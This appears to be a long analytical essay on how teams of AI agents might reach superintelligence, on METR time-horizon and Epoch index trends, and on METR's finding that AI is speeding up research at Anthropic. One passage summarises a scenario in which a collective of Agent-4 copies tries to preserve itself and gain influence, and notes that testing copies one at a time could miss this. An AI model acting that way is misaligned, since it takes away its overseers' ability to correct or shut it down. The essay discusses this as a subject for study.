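The most familiar proposal starts with agents that can each do a person's job and organises them like a firm. *AI 2027* gives the most detailed version. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms then improve only four times as fast, because coding was only one of the limits on research. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario and hardware for the rest, so overall progress doubles.

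By June the copies are organized into divisions with managers, and they make a year of algorithmic progress every month. Most of the human staff can no longer contribute much, though removing them all would still slow research by half. In September the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, and it makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

From March to September, the speed-up of algorithmic progress rises from 4 to 50, but the number of copies multiplied by their speed rises only by a factor of 2.5, from 6 million to 15 million. Most of the difference presumably comes from more capable agents rather than better teamwork. Agent-3 is superhuman only at coding, while a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. The scenario contains a super-agent, because no single copy could make a year's progress in a week, but it gives little reason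 to expect one from copies that stay at human level.

Genewein and colleagues make that stronger claim in *From AGI to ASI*. On their multi-agent route, human-level agents might form fully automated corporations under central direction or trade with one another in markets. Groups that specialise would use fewer resources, and could use the savings to run more agents and specialise further. A large enough group might far exceed any human organisation, even if individual models never got far beyond human level. One reason models might stay near that level is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, the possibility that AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones from raw experience.

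A shortage of labour is unlikely to be the obstacle. On their definition, a superintelligence must beat a group such as 30,000 experts working for ten years, who would put in 300,000 years of work. At 50 times human speed, 300,000 AI copies would match that in about a week, or in ten weeks if some of the thinking would take a human ten years in sequence.

But these would be years of work by a median person. Genewein and colleagues find it "hard to argue" that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence. Their claim is convincing for work that people can split up and check, such as searching a large body of software for security flaws. It is less convincing for problems that depend on one unusual idea, which a crowd of average thinkers might never have or might fail to recognise. They also leave open how much a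 group of near-identical language models can gain from working together.

On this route the super-agent can't arrive before human-level agents. It could follow within weeks, since copying agents requires only hardware, or take years if agents have to learn to work in large organisations. *AI 2027* assumes they must learn. In its scenario, organisations made of the earlier Agent-2 aren't very effective, so OpenBrain trains Agent-3 on research problems that a thousand copies must solve together, and scores them on the result.

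### A patchwork of narrower agents

Tomašev and colleagues think general ability might appear in a network of agents before any single model has it. They call this patchwork AGI, and define AGI as the ability to do any task that people routinely do. Each agent would lack some of the skills needed, but it could pass a task to an agent that had them, buy the result, or break the task into smaller pieces. The agents would differ because companies train models on different material, give them different tools, and build software around them for particular jobs.

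A patchwork of agents should reach human-level capability before any single model does, unless connecting the agents is too difficult or expensive, because the necessary skills can be spread across different models. Suppose human-level work needs three skills, which separate models acquire in 2027, 2028 and 2029, but no single model has all three until 2031. A well-connected network of these models could do human-level work in 2029, two years before any one of them could do it alone.

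Tomašev and colleagues expect the spread of agents to depend on the cost of reorganising work, as the spread of electricity did. If connecting agents stays expensive, there will be few connections and the network won't become very capable. Shared standards could quickly lower that cost. The Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol give agents a common way to use tools and exchange messages. A highly capable network could also emerge suddenly if someone introduced a much better coordinating program, because the agents would already have the skills. It might go unnoticed at first, since no company would have launched a new model for people to test.

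The proposal is weakest where every model lacks the same ability. If no AI can keep learning a job over many months, delegating the job to another AI won't help. Notes, other tools and people may partly make up for this. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if it hired people for narrow specialist or physical tasks while setting its own objectives. This allowance is sensible, but it means a network could qualify without having solved the hardest problems.

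The other difficulty is that one company's general model may improve faster than the market can connect everyone else's specialists. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in December 2025, when most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The faster a single model acquires the missing skills, the less time a patchwork of specialists could be ahead.

A group of models working together can also look like a single system. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in a footnote to *AI 2027* that each of their superhuman coders uses the equivalent of about eight copies of Agent-3, some of which may be smaller or specialised models. A customer would see one very good programmer.

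### Mixed societies of people and AIs

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an editorial in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow as a city does, through billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents. They reject the idea that a single giant mind will emerge. One person might direct many agents, one agent might serve many people, and an agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results.

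They argue mainly from history that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds: larger social groups among primates, then language, then writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. Language models continue the sequence because people trained them on the written record of this cooperation.

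Evans and colleagues also report that individual reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out something like a debate between different perspectives, with questions and corrections, although nobody trained them to do so. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. This supports the view that argument helps reasoning, but it also suggests that one model can get some of the benefits of a team by itself, which makes separate agents less necessary.

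One proposal for building large societies of agents is to borrow from human institutions. A courtroom works because judge, lawyer and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Agents could have similar roles, with rules for how they deal with each other. Agents with different values could also check one another, much as branches of government do. This is a practical way to coordinate agents, and it can draw on a century of social science research on teams.

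Evans and colleagues write that in a very real sense the intelligence explosion "is already here". By their standard that may be true, since people with AI already do things that neither could do alone. But the claim is almost impossible to test, because the editorial names no task that a mixed society of people and AI should be able to do by a given date, and its definition is so broad that the invention of the telephone would also count as part of an intelligence explosion.

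A mixed society of people and AI agents could form before AI reaches human level, because people can supply whatever abilities the agents lack. But people also limit how fast it can work. If 5% of the work still has to happen at human speed, even infinitely fast agents can't speed up the whole job more than 20 times (1 / 0.05). At 1%, the limit is 100 times. Organisations would therefore have a strong incentive to remove people from the slowest steps, and a society that began as mixed could end up mostly artificial.

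### When a team counts as one agent

A super-agent has to act towards common ends, so great collective ability isn't enough. A market, for example, can achieve things that no single trader could, but it has no aims of its own. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group such as a corporation can be an agent, with beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members.

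Ordinary voting can lead a team to a decision that most of its members would reject. Suppose three agents must decide whether to release a program, and their rule is to release it only if the code is correct and the servers are ready. The first agent thinks both are true. The second thinks the code is correct but the servers aren't ready, and the third thinks the reverse. If the team votes on each question separately, each passes two to one and the program is released, even though two of the three agents would have decided against it. To predict the decision, one would have to know the team's procedure as well as its members.

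To be an agent, a team that makes one such decision also needs goals that last from one decision to the next and a shared memory. The memory lets current members act on what earlier members learned and promised. A company keeps its contracts and plans when employees leave. A team of AIs could do the same with files or a common store of memories, even if each copy ran for only an hour.

In *AI 2027*, people at OpenBrain begin to use "Agent-4" to mean the whole collection of copies. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend this usage by arguing that the copies are far more alike than the members of any human organisation and have no real factions. They also imagine that individual copies don't mind being shut down, because it happens constantly during research, but that the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, as corporations and bureaucracies often do. This is a guess about a fictional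 system, but if it's right, testing one copy at a time could miss the goals that matter most.

Kokotajlo has since counted minds the same way. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined up to five companies, each with one to three of its smartest AIs running in a million copies, and said this would mean "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. Counting by model is reasonable if training gives all the copies the same lasting goals, but it works badly if their instructions matter more. For example, two copies of one model might negotiate for opposite sides in a lawsuit, and nobody would call them a single agent.

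A company of copies with one owner could therefore become a super-agent quite easily, while a patchwork or a mixed society might never become one, however much it achieved. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI in a mature market of agents as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. They suggest watching for groups within the network that exchange unusually large amounts of information and stay together from one task to the next. Common goals would be most likely to form in such a group, and investigators could look for one without first settling whether the whole network is intelligent.

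## What the trends in measured ability show

A team's results depend heavily on how good its agents are, and forecasters disagree about how fast agents are improving. Many of the early dates forecast for human-level AI come from extending trends in test results that have risen steadily for years. The best known is the trend in METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

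### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Each task has a clear goal, and a program can check the result. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. One very slow attempt affects this less than it would affect an ordinary average.

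An AI agent then tries each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before METR analyses the results, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to success against the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)ᵇ],

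where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h / 4^(1/b).

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two points make b about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at about two thirds of one-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

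A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR also counts only tasks that form one connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

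### From four minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point.

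| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 4 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours (at first 14.5) | About 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | – |

From GPT-4 to the early Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 240-fold in about three years. That is nearly eight doublings, or one every four to five months.

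The recent figures are much less certain than the older ones. METR first gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14.5 hours, then corrected a statistical mistake in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the later figure of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." One reason is that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to locate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

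METR (2026) had already enlarged the task set in January to measure more capable models. The new set had 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR added the early Mythos Preview to the chart in May, the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For a while after that, METR's page gave no horizon for several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

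In November, METR extended the chart again, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the old set. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have time horizons of about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR mostly estimated the human times for the new tasks, since measuring them could mean paying several experts to spend a month each on the same problem. It also added open-ended tasks that no program can mark, such as designing a new test for AI models, and the models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain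 hard to establish.

Errors in the human times matter less for forecasting than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts, tasks that only one or two people had tried, and times that were guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low, but it would move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about five months if horizons double every four months.

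ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those people would have finished sooner than typical experts, and the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, which would change the slope.

### Extending the line

The simplest forecast takes the latest horizon, picks a longer one, and counts the doublings between them. A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the number of doublings is

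log₂ (167 / 16) ≈ 3.4.

Counting from May 2026, when METR published the 16-hour figure, the horizon would reach one month in about 14 months (summer 2027) if it doubles every four months, or in about 24 months (spring 2028) if it doubles every seven months.

The 80% horizon gives later dates because it starts at three hours rather than 16. It needs 5.8 doublings to reach a month, which it would do in spring 2028 or autumn 2029. A superexponential curve, the kind titotal objected to, gives earlier dates. In the last column below, the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

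| Target | Months needed if every doubling takes 7 months | If every doubling takes 4 months | If doublings start at 4 months and shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month, 50% success | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| A working month, 80% success | 41 | 23 | 18 |
| A working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 49 | 28 | 21 |
| A working year, 80% success | 66 | 38 | 25 |

All twelve projections start from the same measurement of the same model, but their dates range from spring 2027 to late 2031. The shape of the curve has little effect on the date for the nearest target but a large effect on the date for the furthest. On the curve where each doubling takes less time than the last, any target, however distant, would be reached within 40 months, by September 2029.

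GPT-6 Astra's result gives an early check on the doubling time. METR's published figures rose from 16 hours to a 40-hour week in about six months, which is 1.3 doublings. That fits a doubling time of four or five months much better than one of seven. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month around the summer of 2027.

There is some reason to expect the trend to bend upward. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses evidence that the logistic curve has been getting flatter, so that a newer model's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If the curve were completely flat and started above 50%, it would never drop to 50%, and the horizon would be infinite. But the author calls the trend noisy and would rather extrapolate the horizons than the slope. The flattening became statistically significant across companies only once Claude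 Opus 4.5 was in the data. In METR's original paper, an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

The trend could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, attributes much of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small share of their computing budget, but they can't once it is a large share. The essay therefore predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027. Growth hadn't slowed by November, when the doubling time of 3.6 months matched the tenfold yearly growth that the essay started from. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown, and because tiny differences in data from only the rising part of such a curve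 produce very different ceilings. The data therefore can't show when growth will end, and a forecaster has to estimate that from other evidence, such as the supply of chips and power.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids depending on one set of tasks. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones score close to full marks. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks with a statistical method similar to the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a number a for how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

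1 / [1 + e^(−a(C − D))],

and a computer looks for the values that best match all the published results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4 and a model from late 2026 may have no useful test in common, but the models released between them took tests in common with both, and this is enough to put all of them on the same scale.

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days.

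The index has risen roughly linearly while time horizons have grown exponentially, but the two trends are compatible. If horizons double every four months and the index rises 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points, so the same progress looks linear on one chart and exponential on the other. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that neither picture is the true one. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether a point on the index is the same amount of extra ability at 100 as at 170. The charts can show that one model is better than another, but not whether ability itself is growing exponentially.

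A change of pace on a single scale is easier to interpret. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, and companies have concentrated their training on them. A fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule one out.

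Nobody has established which score on the index corresponds to human-level AI. Hong found that the two highest-scoring models still fell short of Epoch's own standard for an employee, so a score of 174 is evidently not enough for that job. Extending the trend line gives a score of 188 by late 2027, but we can infer very little from that about what a model with that score could do.

### Objections to the time-horizon chart

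The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the chart in 2025. They objected that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary standard, and that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

A 50% success rate is partly an average over tasks an agent always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. METR also finds that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend to the 50% one, and expects the same at higher success rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

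With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three, the logistic curve gives a rough 99% horizon of about four minutes. That estimate is far outside the range METR has measured, but it suggests that Marcus and Davis are right to care about the threshold. An agent that fails half the time is still very useful for writing code that a computer can test, because it can try again. If nobody can easily spot the failures, the four-minute figure is more relevant, and it would have to double seven times to reach a working day.

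Their second objection can be tested statistically. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise fairly evenly over most of the range, so human time is a decent guide to it for this kind of task. But between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 was at the bottom of this easy stretch and GPT-5 was well past the top, so the chart probably exaggerates the progress between them. The easy stretch doesn't explain the growth since GPT-5, which has all come in the range where longer tasks are harder.

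Most of the tasks are about software, which is a more serious limitation for forecasting human-level AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other domains, including self-driving and operating a computer, using data that were often less reliable. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some occupation is a hundredth of its horizon in software but grows at the same rate, it is 6.6 doublings behind. That is a lag of a little over two years if horizons double every four months, and nearly four years if they double every seven. If growth in that occupation is also slower, the lag could be decades.

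The tasks are also much tidier than ordinary work. They come with full instructions and don't involve dealing with other people. AI did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and in a later study, its performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. The human testers are closer to new hires than to employees who already know the project, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need.

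Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. He finds that at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. According to Faisal, the horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. If the METR horizon and the real-work horizon both doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work lagged by only about 20 months. Naam argues that they don't, because OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extended METR trend.

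Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. It compares the companies' data with horizons inferred from scores on the Epoch index, some of the jobs that staff gave to AI may have been impossible, and little or none of the data comes from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. None of these seems likely to explain a factor of 33, and the data do come from real work. A few months of figures from OpenAI are much weaker evidence about the rate of growth.

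Even a perfect measurement would not settle which time horizon counts as human-level. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR says that a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a working day, week, month and year, which are just convenient units, and describes the results as extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace products.

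Defenders of the method can reply that the choice of threshold matters less than it seems to, provided growth stays exponential. The two thresholds in the first *AI 2027* model differ 80-fold, but that is only 6.3 doublings, or about two years at the current pace. A two-year error is small in a forecast that might otherwise be wrong by decades, but it is enough to move the predicted date from 2027 to 2029. At seven months per doubling, the same gap amounts to more than three and a half years.

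In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra wonders whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down for tasks that take several weeks of full-time work. Five people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but most year-long projects consist of smaller jobs that several people can do at once. A team of agents with week-long horizons might therefore finish a year's work if something could divide the project sensibly and combine the results. In that case, a single model's horizon would be a poor guide to what AI could do, and how well agents work together would matter much more than when that horizon reached a month or a year.

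## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that whatever drove it will continue at the same rate. For most of the history of AI, people drove progress by running experiments on computers. If AI now does much of this work, progress may be faster than the old trends suggest, and in November 2026 METR concluded that this was already happening at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, based more on this finding than on any other evidence.

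### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Donations fund METR's work. It takes no fees from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

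The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one way of analysing the scores. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

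Much also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz says he thinks these internal models rule out a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived with an otherwise unchanged pace, though he notes that one could argue for this from the public models alone. Adding the latest of the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published, to 1.9.

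METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The newest models get close to full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

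Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

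Bot Mutiny also lists some weaknesses in the process. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the unpublished version of that report, its central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. The two estimates are close, which is mildly reassuring, but METR used Anthropic's data, so its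 figure isn't independent confirmation.

Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. Its threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatically accelerated" threshold.

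### Why 1.7-fold progress needs much more than 1.7-fold uplift

We can reproduce the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI by treating METR's doubling as the product of two factors, one from AI and one from everything else, and giving AI 80% of it on a logarithmic scale. AI then contributes

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74,

and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The two multiply to 2. In *AI 2027*, AI-driven acceleration reached this level five months later than it did at Anthropic.

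A 1.7-fold acceleration of progress is a much larger claim than a 1.7-fold uplift, which means only that researchers work 1.7 times as fast. Faster researchers don't give the company more computing power for training, and they still have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose that half of normal progress comes from training compute and half from algorithms, as in *AI 2027*, and that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, as Cotra assumes. An uplift of U then multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by √U and the pace of overall progress by (1 + √U) / 2.

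| Uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.07 |
| 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Making researchers 1.7 times as fast would therefore speed up progress by only about 15%. AI would have to make them nearly six times as fast to speed up progress 1.7-fold.

Cotra similarly estimates that doubling overall progress initially takes an uplift of roughly 4 to 9. After several months at the faster pace, researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner than they otherwise would have, so she thinks the uplift needed today may be about 10. She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. That would help far more than hiring nine more people for each researcher, because large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. Cotra doubts that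 Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

### How much faster the researchers are

Anthropic's staff report that AI speeds up their work roughly tenfold. They used emoji to answer informal polls about the latest model on the company's chat system, and by October 2026 the reported speedup had reached 12 times. Cotra finds that this matches her own estimate surprisingly well, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

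Self-reports of this kind have a poor record. Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 carried little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

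People can also work faster without producing much more value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. If a small analysis takes almost no effort with AI, people run analyses they would once have skipped, and most of those are worth less than the work they did before.

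Counting code avoids relying on impressions, but it also doesn't show how valuable the work is. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nonetheless argues that it implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if coding counts for a third of a researcher's output in a standard economic model, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^(1/3), which is 2. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions.

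Cotra's argument requires uplift in a strict sense. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the fourfold uplift that staff reported in the spring. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

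Tadepalli's main objection to the METR findings is that such numbers have absurd consequences. He had at first accepted METR's account, and had shown that a sevenfold uplift in Greenblatt's model gave an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.6. He then calculated that the same uplift would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of the computing power it uses for experiments, than give up frontier AI. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both claims.

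The 98% figure fits a simple rule in which a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. Under that rule, a company would need 7², or 49, times as many researchers to work seven times as fast. If AI gives the same speed-up, the company could keep one researcher in 49, about 2%, and work as fast as its full staff would without frontier AI. This result is less absurd if large teams are even less efficient than the rule implies, but it's still hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training.

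OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. He thinks the true uplift is a little higher. He also suspects that asking for a multiple leads people to exaggerate, since those who say they are 12 times as productive would be less likely to say they are 1,100% more productive.

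The survey's figure of 1.3 understates AI's total effect because it compares the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful. If GPT-5.2 gave an uplift of 1.5 over no AI, the total would be 1.3 × 1.5, or nearly 2. But this correction is too small to support the high estimates. To reach the 5.8 in the table, GPT-5.2 would have needed an uplift of about 4.5, more than Anthropic's staff reported for a newer model in April 2026. A better defense of the high estimates is that OpenAI and Anthropic are different companies, and that a median can miss a few researchers who gain far more and whose work matters most.

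OpenAI's published statistics sound much more impressive than its survey results. Kahn (2026) reported in September that the company's agents produce over three days' worth of research for each day its researchers work. If that output were as valuable as the researchers' own, few of them would hesitate to give up 40% of their colleagues for better AI. Presumably, much of what the agents produce is work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

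### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. If computing power for experiments had been twice its trend level, Greenblatt's model would give a 1.24-fold acceleration with no change in AI's contribution. Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, because a company should give its researchers more computing power to test their ideas as they become more productive. He expects this extra computing power to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does.

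This would greatly reduce the uplift needed. In the simple model above, overall progress at 1.9 times the old pace requires an uplift of about 7.8 if experimental compute stays on trend, but 3.9 if it doubles relative to trend. An uplift of four is still large, but it's more plausible than eight or twelve.

Tadepalli's explanation doesn't entirely rule out AI as a cause, since he expects Anthropic to expand its experiments because AI has made its researchers more productive. The difference matters more for forecasts, because a company can double the share of its computers that it gives to experiments only once or twice before it has none left to reassign. Anthropic's records presumably show how much it has already reassigned, but readers can't tell from the public report.

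New methods can also speed up progress, whether humans or AI invent them. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in April to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models alone can't explain METR's result, because the first of them appeared during METR's baseline period. But another good idea from a human researcher could have had a similar effect.

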